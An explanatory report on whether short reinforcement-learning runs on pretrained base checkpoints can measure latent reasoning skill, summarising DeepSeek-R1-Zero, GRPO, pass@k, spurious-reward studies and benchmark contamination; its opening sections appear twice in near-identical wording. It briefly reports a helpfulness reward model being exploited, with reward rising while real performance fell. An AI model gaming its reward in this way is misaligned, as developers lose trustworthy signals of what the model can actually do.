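# Short reinforcement-learning runs on base checkpoints as a test of reasoning and agentic skill

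## Reinforcement learning on a model that has only been pretrained

A short reinforcement-learning run on a base checkpoint shows what an unfinished language model could do with a little more training. A developer takes a saved copy of the model, has it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, adjusts it towards the successful attempts for a small fixed number of steps, and compares its scores before and after. The idea goes back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model from about one correct answer in six to more than two in three on a hard mathematics examination, without training it on any worked solutions after pretraining. DeepSeek's run was long and expensive, so its result doesn't settle whether a short run can measure a model's ability.

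### Base models and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first stage of building a large language model. The developer feeds a neural network a huge quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind the January 2025 result, has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained on instructions or reasoning is called a base model. Developers also save copies of the weights during pretraining. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working base model trained on less text than the final one.

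Base models tend to score below their real skill, for reasons that have little to do with mathematics or programming. A base model continues text, so after an exercise it may write a solution or, as many textbook pages do, four more exercises. It may solve the problem and then invent and answer another, so that a grading program that reads the last number grades the wrong answer. It may also put the result in the middle of a sentence, where the program does not look. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives one measure of the problem. On IF-Eval, which tests whether outputs obey explicit formatting instructions, DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 58.6, while DeepSeek-V3, the same model after the usual further training, scored 86.1.

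Few-shot prompting, which places several solved examples before the question so that the model continues the pattern, is a partial remedy. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested their base checkpoints with eight examples because these models "cannot reliably follow question-answering instructions", and eight scored best among the numbers they tried. But prompting doesn't change the model's weights. If a model finds the right method once in thirty attempts, a better prompt may help somewhat, but it will rarely make the model use that method consistently.

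### Supervised examples and checkable rewards

Further training takes two main forms. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects questions with written answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. SFT quickly teaches a model to answer a question, stop, and put the result where a reader expects it. But the written answers contain solutions, so a higher score afterwards may reflect what the model learned from them rather than skill it already had.

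Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, without giving it solutions. Each attempt receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. A complete attempt, from the end of the question to the end of the model's output, is called a rollout. The kind of RL relevant here is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program does the scoring. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against test cases.

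The alternative is a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate human judgements of quality, but it is easier to exploit. Guo and colleagues tried a reward model for helpfulness and found that the reward rose while the trained model's performance on programming-contest problems fell. A program that checks a number against an answer key is much harder to exploit this way, but it limits the method to tasks that have an answer key.

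This report uses "direct RL" for RL on a base model with no SFT beforehand.

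## Reinforcement learning on a model that has only been pretrained

A short reinforcement-learning run on a base checkpoint tests what an unfinished language model could do with a little more training. A developer takes a saved copy of the model, has it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, trains it for a small, fixed number of steps to make the successful attempts more likely, and compares its scores before and after. The idea goes back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model's score on a hard mathematics exam from about one correct answer in six to more than two in three, without training it on any worked solutions after pretraining. DeepSeek's run was long and expensive, and whether a short one can measure a model's ability is a separate question.

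### Base models and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first stage of building a large language model. The developer feeds a neural network a huge quantity of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind the January 2025 result, has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A model at this point, before any training on instructions or reasoning, is a base model. Developers also save copies of the weights during pretraining. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working base model trained on less text.

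Base models tend to score below their real skill in mathematics and programming, largely because they are trained only to continue text. Given an exercise, a base model may write a solution, or it may write four more exercises, as many textbook pages do. It may solve the problem and then invent and answer another, so that a grading program that reads the last number grades the wrong answer. It may also put the result in the middle of a sentence, where the program does not look. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives one measure of the problem. On IF-Eval, which tests whether outputs obey explicit instructions about their form, DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 58.6, while DeepSeek-V3, the same model after the usual further training, scored 86.1.

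Few-shot prompting, which places several solved examples before the question so that the model continues the pattern, is a partial remedy. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested their base checkpoints with eight such examples because these models "cannot reliably follow question-answering instructions", and eight gave the best scores of the numbers they tried. But prompting does not change the weights. If a model finds the right method once in thirty attempts, a better prompt may help somewhat, but it will rarely make the model use that method consistently.

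### Supervised examples and checkable rewards

Further training can do that, and it comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with written answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. SFT is good at teaching a model to answer a question, stop, and put the result where a reader expects it. But the written answers contain solutions, so a higher score afterwards may reflect what the model learned from them more than the skill it already had.

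In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a problem without being shown a solution, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The relevant variety here is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the score. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against test cases. The alternative is to score rollouts with a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate judgements of quality, which is easier to exploit. When Guo and colleagues tried a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the trained model's performance on programming-contest problems fell.

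When a developer applies RL to a base model with no SFT beforehand (direct RL), the training reinforces only solutions the model wrote itself. This makes direct RL attractive as a test of the skill the model already has. But the results don't reflect existing skill alone, because the model can also learn new methods by trial and error, and a longer run gives it more opportunity to do so.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

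DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had designed as a less compute-intensive substitute for an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem.

For each problem the model produces a group of n rollouts, and the checking program gives each one a reward, r₁ to rₙ. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the rollout's advantage:

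$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Finally, the algorithm changes the weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two mechanisms keep the change small. Clipping limits how much a shift in a rollout's probability can count in a single update, and a penalty grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference copy.

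If 2 rollouts in a group of 16 are correct and earn 1, and the other 14 are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. With 8 correct out of 16, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Each correct rollout therefore gets more weight in the update when successes are rarer, which is useful when a base model succeeds only occasionally.

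Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation biases the training, as does normalising by the length of the response. They find that removing both stops the model from producing ever longer wrong answers.

If all 16 rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to learning apart from the pull back towards the reference copy. The same happens when all 16 are correct, so GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

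Many runs are an exception because they also give a format reward, a bonus for presenting the answer in the required form whether or not it is correct. If only some answers in a group of 16 wrong ones have that form, their rewards differ and the update trains the model to use the required form.

### Pass@k

GRPO depends on occasional successes, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it will work. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Bansal and colleagues take the measure from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

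Running k attempts once and recording whether any succeeded would give a noisy figure. It is better to draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random choice of k from those n would contain no correct answer. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

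If a model answers a problem correctly in 2 of 64 samples, its pass@1 is 2/64, or 3.1%. The chance that 8 samples drawn at random from those 64 are all wrong is (56 × 55)/(64 × 63), or 0.764, so pass@8 is about 23.6%. Pass@32 is about 75%. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average pass@k over all its problems.

Two base models with the same average pass rate can differ in how much GRPO can improve them. A model that always solves 1 problem in 32 and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 3.1%, and so does a model with a 1 in 32 chance of solving each problem on any attempt. At pass@32, the first model still scores 3.1%, while the second reaches about 64%. GRPO would not improve the first model, because all rollouts for a given problem would get the same reward. For the second, with 16 rollouts per problem, about 40% of groups would contain at least one success to reinforce.

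If none of 64 samples is correct, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k. But a model with a true success rate as high as 4.6% would get that result about one time in twenty.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo and colleagues left out SFT on purpose. They hypothesized that human-written solutions might narrow the range of methods the model explored, partly because such solutions often omit the checking and backtracking that hard problems need.

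The prompt was a short template with instructions to write the reasoning first and then the answer, each inside its own pair of tags. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and correct use of the tags. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. It took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Pass@1 started at 15.6%, but the reported end point differs between versions of the paper. It is 71.0% in the first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, and 77.9% in both the revised preprint and the peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement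 learning*. The peer-reviewed figure is the better one to cite. All three versions also report 86.7%, which is the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples rather than pass@1.

The gain was far from uniform across skills, as scores from the revised preprint show.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3 (usual further training) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero (direct RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 (%) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
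| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions across many subjects | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| IF-Eval, obeying instructions about form | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |

On IF-Eval the model scored worse than its base model. The only format the run rewarded was its own pair of tags, and the training did not carry over to other instructions. Guo and colleagues also describe the model's reasoning as hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one solution, which they attribute to a pretraining corpus mostly in those two languages. To get a usable product, DeepSeek-R1, they brought back SFT and alternated it with RL.

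A run of a few hundred steps would have shown the early gains on easy problems and missed most of the later changes. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, the model soon reached 90 to 95% on the three easier levels and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. Around step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The researchers also counted uses of the word "wait" as a sign that the model was rechecking its work. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

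The base model seems to have had some of this skill before RL. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produces the kind of self-correcting "Aha moment" that DeepSeek had presented as a product of RL. Guo and colleagues count a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words over the run, so the base model was already using some. They also acknowledge that it may have picked up knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pretraining data, but some of the web pages in it contained many answers that those models had written. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, which in their account let the model propose plausible solutions from which RL could pick out the good ones.

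A control run used a much smaller model, Qwen2-Math-7B. It came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so it can't have been trained on o1's output. After about 10,000 steps of RL it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This makes it unlikely that RL works only by bringing out reasoning that a model learned from o1's output during pretraining. Qwen2-Math-7B could still have learned from the answers of earlier chatbots, which were all over the web by 2024.

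Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, is another concern. DeepSeek deleted any pretraining text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot catch paraphrases. The base model's data ran to July 2024, months after AIME 2024. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, held after that cutoff, is a cleaner test. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

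### What a small run might measure

In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained checkpoints "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". A more exact term for that potential is latent capability, meaning the score a model would reach on a task after more training of a stated kind and budget, beyond what it shows when prompted. The definition has to include the kind and budget because the score isn't a property of the base model alone. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, reached 39.2% on AIME 2024 after one kind of training and 77.9% after another.

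A small RL run like DeepSeek's, repeated on checkpoints saved during pretraining, might reveal latent capability while pretraining is still going on. The reason to keep the runs small is cost. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at the rental price that Guo and colleagues assume, so twenty checkpoints would cost about $4 million. A short run, which stops at a fixed small budget whether or not the model is still improving, might cost a hundredth as much. In the nearest published experiment, Bansal and colleagues applied direct RL to checkpoints throughout the pretraining of a one-billion-weight model. They trained every run until it stopped improving, so their results, like most of the evidence, bear only indirectly on short runs.

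A developer might want such a run for any of three purposes, and they differ greatly in how much they ask of it.

Ranking checkpoints is the least demanding use of a short run. The developer wants to know whether the latest checkpoint has more potential than the previous one, or which of two data mixtures is producing the better reasoner. A short run that achieves only a fifth of the eventual gain is enough, provided it achieves roughly the same fraction for each checkpoint. The ranking goes wrong when checkpoints differ in something that a short run fixes quickly. For example, an early checkpoint that hasn't learned to mark its final answer could improve more than a later one that has, even if the two are equally good at mathematics.

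Estimating the score after full training is harder, since the developer needs a rule that converts an early gain into a final one. In DeepSeek's run, the jump that followed the longer rollouts at step 8,200 came nearly four-fifths of the way through, and no curve fitted to the first few hundred steps would have predicted it. The rule would also have to account for the base model, because the same procedure yields very different gains on different base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of direct RL on a range of open base models, lists models' "inherent abilities" among the factors that decide the outcome.

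Short runs are hardest to use for ruling a skill out. A gain gives a lower bound on what the model can reach, if it is more than better formatting or sharper sampling of answers the model could already find, but the absence of a gain gives no upper bound. Guo and colleagues found that their early runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, yet their run on Qwen2-Math-7B, also a small model, did well. GRPO can also fail to bring out a skill that a model rarely shows. Suppose a model solves each problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a short run lasts 100 steps at DeepSeek's settings of 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Only about 50 of the run's 3,200 groups would contain a correct answer. The score could easily stay flat, even though the model had the skill and a longer run, or a few hundred worked examples, might have brought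 it out.

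## Why the same run gains more on one base model than on another

How much a base model's score rises in a short RL run depends only partly on its skill at the task. With the same RL recipe, some base models improve a great deal and others barely improve, and their starting scores are a poor predictor of which ones will gain more. Much of the difference comes from the pretraining data, which affects the style of a model's solutions and how often it checks its own work, and which sometimes contains the test problems.

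### One recipe on ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo*, the broadest comparison, applied direct RL with GRPO to ten open base models. Six belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the others come from Meta (Llama), Mistral, and DeepSeek. Each run used about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no format reward. The researchers used the same training settings for every model, but they matched the difficulty of the problems to the model and gave four of the weaker models simpler prompts, because complicated ones made their training unstable.

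The table shows percentage accuracy before and after RL. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. The six tests in the average also include AIME 2024, the easier AMC 2023 contest, and two collections of university and olympiad problems.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests | Gain in the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
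| Mistral-7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 5.3 → 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 10.6 → 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 27.6 → 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 12.1 → 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 | 18.5 → 36.1 | 17.6 |
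| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 37.2 → 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 → 94.4 | 65.4 → 80.2 | 43.2 → 56.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 45.9 → 61.9 | 16.0 |

Every model improved, but their ranking changed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started three points below Qwen2.5-7B and finished four points above it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has less than a fifth as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B, yet it gained 1.5 times as many points.

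Similar gains can also have different causes. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B both gained a little over 13 points on average. About two-thirds of Mistral-7B's gain came from GSM8K, and part of that jump probably came from the model learning to answer once and stop. Its reasoning showed no obvious improvement. Many of its outputs ran to the length limit, and on inspection these were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Qwen2.5-14B already scored 91.6% on GSM8K, and nearly all of its improvement was on harder tests.

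Gains also depend on the reward. *SimpleRL-Zoo* repeated some runs with a strict format rule that gave −1 to any response without its answer in a marked box. Llama-3.1-8B rarely followed the rule at first. Its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from the start but still ended up less accurate, with shorter reasoning, than it did without the rule.

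Problem difficulty had opposite effects on two models of the same size. The researchers made three problem sets of about 8,000 each: an easy one from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, a medium one from MATH levels 1 to 4, and a hard one from levels 3 to 5. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and its training collapsed on the hard set because it rarely found a correct answer to reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B did worse as the problems got easier. Comparing these two models on a single problem set would therefore partly measure how well the set suited each one.

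SFT before RL did not solve the problem of weak instruction-following. When the researchers first trained Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions, it started RL with a higher score but finished below the run that skipped SFT. The shortfall was larger after 500 steps of SFT than after 100.

### RL settles on one style from the pretraining data

It is hard to say why one open model responds better to RL than another, because most developers do not publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on data mixtures they had assembled. Most mixtures contained general mathematical text plus one or more of three large sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable style. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions written as code, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8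 million in code laid out differently, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million in ordinary prose. The researchers then ran RL on GSM8K problems, mostly with PPO, and counted how many of the model's solutions followed each style.

A 150-million-weight model pretrained on all three sets at first mixed their styles. Within one pass through the training problems, it was writing almost everything in the TinyGSM style, and its accuracy rose fastest during that switch. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. Training with GRPO produced the same pattern, though less stably.

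RL can raise a base model's score a lot by changing which style of solution it writes, even if the model gets no better at any style. Suppose a model writes 30% of its solutions in a style that is right 40% of the time, and the other 70% in a style that is right 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 19%. If RL only makes it use the better style every time, pass@1 rises to 40%. A second model that already used the better style every time would start at 40% and gain nothing from this change.

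RL does not always move a model to its more accurate style. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models on TinyGSM together with either four or eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1. With four passes, the base model wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and RL moved it to the more accurate TinyGSM style. With eight passes, the base model started with a similar mix and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but RL moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style and it ended with a lower score. A developer could not have predicted from the starting mix which model would gain more. Model size also affects which style a model ends up using. The 1-billion-weight model was pretrained on the same three datasets as the smaller one, but it settled on prose.

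Some of the improvement carried over to other problems. After RL on GSM8K, the 1-billion-weight models whose pretraining had included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points on MATH-500; one rose from 33.4% to 43.6%. The model whose pretraining had included solved problems only from TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems modelled on MATH, so the largest gains went to models already trained on similar problems. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, pass@1 hardly changed.

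### Habits of checking and backtracking

Style also includes what a model does when a solution is going wrong. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at similarly low accuracy, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

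Around step 30, Qwen's responses suddenly became much longer and more accurate. A run of 20 steps might have shown no difference between the two models.

Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four behaviors in the outputs: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

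To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first gave Llama a small amount of SFT on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. Llama then improved under RL as much as Qwen did. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left it at about 30 to 35%. Llama did just as well when every example solution was wrong but still showed the habits. This is good evidence that Llama needed to learn the habits and did not need correct solutions.

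The researchers also tried to instill the habits through pretraining. They selected web documents on mathematics that showed checking, backtracking and similar habits, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama again kept pace with Qwen under RL. A control set of the same size, made the same way from documents without the habits, brought only a limited improvement. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on more than a million times as many tokens. A very small change in the data can therefore double the skill that a 250-step run appears to show, at least on this one puzzle.

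*OctoThinker* (2025) reports a larger intervention of the same kind. Its researchers had noticed that under RL, Llama models tended to guess a final answer too early and repeat themselves, so they gave the models extra mid-training, the late phase of pretraining in which developers switch to selected, task-focused data. The first stage used 200 billion tokens of high-quality text at a constant learning rate. In the second stage, the learning rate fell, and they trained three branches on short worked reasoning, long worked reasoning, or both. They report that this made Llama a suitable base for RL and that, in tests of up to 100 billion tokens, models gained noticeably more from RL after more mid-training. In an earlier experiment, adding long reasoning to the data had made the RL stage unstable.

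Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that some of these habits may have to be present before RL can work. *SimpleRL-Zoo* gives reason to doubt that. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked its work or backtracked at the start, but did so in about half of its responses after direct RL, and it had one of the largest gains of the ten models. Llama-3.1-8B also began to check its work three to four times as often. A larger model or more varied problems may make a habit easier to find by trial and error. But in a short run, a model that already has the habit has a head start.

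### What direct RL missed in Qwen2.5-32B

RL also doesn't necessarily find everything a base model can learn. In the first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues trained the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways. One was direct RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other was distillation, in this case SFT on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

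| Test (% correct) | Direct RL, over 10,000 steps | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, recent programming-contest problems | 40.2 | 57.2 |

*SimpleRL-Zoo*'s much smaller run on the same base reached 27.2% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 samples per problem. The latent capability of Qwen2.5-32B on this exam could therefore be estimated at 27%, 47% or 73%, depending on the training. Unlike the others, the distilled model learned from a far larger model's examples, so some of its extra 26 points surely came from what it was taught. But a base of this size could clearly learn to use methods that 10,000 steps of RL had not brought out. This matters most to a developer who wants to rule a skill out, since anyone with access to a stronger model's outputs could train the base in the same way.

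### Gains from one example, or from no information at all

The gain from a run can also overstate what a model learned from feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL on a single problem with a known answer can improve a model as much as RL on thousands of problems. The paper concludes that the reasoning ability was already "buried in the base model" and that a little training was enough to bring it out.

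In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) took this further by making the reward worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems for 300 steps of GRPO in each run, changed only the reward rule, and measured the gains on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for matching the model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| 1 for matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
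| 1 at random, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

In the same study, RL on one example gained 26.0 points. Other probabilities for the random reward, from 0.001 to 0.7, gave similar gains at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, because every rollout then gets the same reward and the advantage is zero.

These effects mostly did not appear outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues tried the same rewards on Meta's Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and on OLMo2-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data. These models improved little or got worse with uninformative rewards, though OLMo2-7B still gained substantially from correct rewards. One-example training also gave no gain on most non-Qwen models. Within the Qwen family, smaller models benefited less from random rewards.

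One explanation is again a change of style. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share with code was about 90% or more. These figures imply a starting score of about 49%. If the model used code every time with the same accuracy, it would score 60.9%, a gain of about 11.5 points, which is roughly half of what random rewards produced. The estimate is crude because the model may write code mainly on problems that suit it, but style alone probably does not account for the whole gain.

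In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can count, makes training with random rewards favour behaviour that was already common in the base model. Without clipping, the pushes towards and away from each kind of answer should cancel out on average, because a rollout's advantage has nothing to do with its content when rewards are random.

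Another part of the gain may come from a poor starting prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same group, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. If that figure is in percentage points, like the group's other gains, it is nearly as large as the effect of random-reward RL. In an online critique of this line of research, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat few-shot prompting of the base model, which requires no training, before anyone claims that it improves reasoning.

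### Had Qwen2.5-Math seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination and tested for it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving each model the first 60% of a test problem and asking it to continue. A model that has never seen the problem is unlikely to guess the exact wording of the rest. The table shows how often the continuation matched the original word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
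|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only the truncated problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also produced the right answer to 53.6% of MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's figure fell to 2.0% on LiveMathBench. AIME 2025 and that edition of LiveMathBench are newer than the models, so this pattern would be expected if the older tests had been in Qwen's pretraining data. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on an exam where one problem is worth 3.3.

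Wu and colleagues also found that the usual starting score was too low, because Qwen's official chat template, the fixed layout used to prompt instruction-tuned models, made the base models much less accurate. Most of the apparent RL gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only returned it to the score it had without the template. This may help explain why the same model had the largest average gain in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. It started 23 points behind Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, which is odd for a math model, and finished almost level with it.

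Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of any length, so that no test item could have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason uninformative rewards appear to work on Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

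### Random rewards on new problems

Not everyone accepts this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) acknowledges that Qwen2.5-Math may be contaminated, and notes that Alibaba's technical report mentions how similar the training and validation sets of MATH are. But the paper attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

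The newest evidence is also the closest to the short run a developer would want to do on checkpoints. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints from the pretraining and mid-training of OLMo2-7B for exactly 500 steps each, with either correct or random rewards. They used newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, which the model cannot have memorised. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so checkpoints that score the same when prompted can respond very differently to RL.

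At the end of ordinary pretraining, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After 5 billion more tokens, from the task-focused data of mid-training, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four added little to the average. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A study that tested a single OLMo model could easily miss the effect, which may be why Shao and colleagues did not see it. The result also conflicts less with Wu and colleagues' findings than it first appears to, since they too found the effect of random rewards erratic. The two studies disagree on whether the occasional large gain needs memorised test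 items, and on these arithmetic problems it evidently does not.

Mao and colleagues then checked whether the gains depended on which answers were rewarded. They saved a fixed set of rollouts with random rewards and trained both the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one on the same data, 16 times each. When the rollouts came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining one gained 2.9. When the rollouts came from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training one gained 4.5 points on average, with one run going from 13.5% to 80.0%, and the pretraining one gained 0.6. Because both checkpoints trained on the same data, the difference in gains must come from the models.

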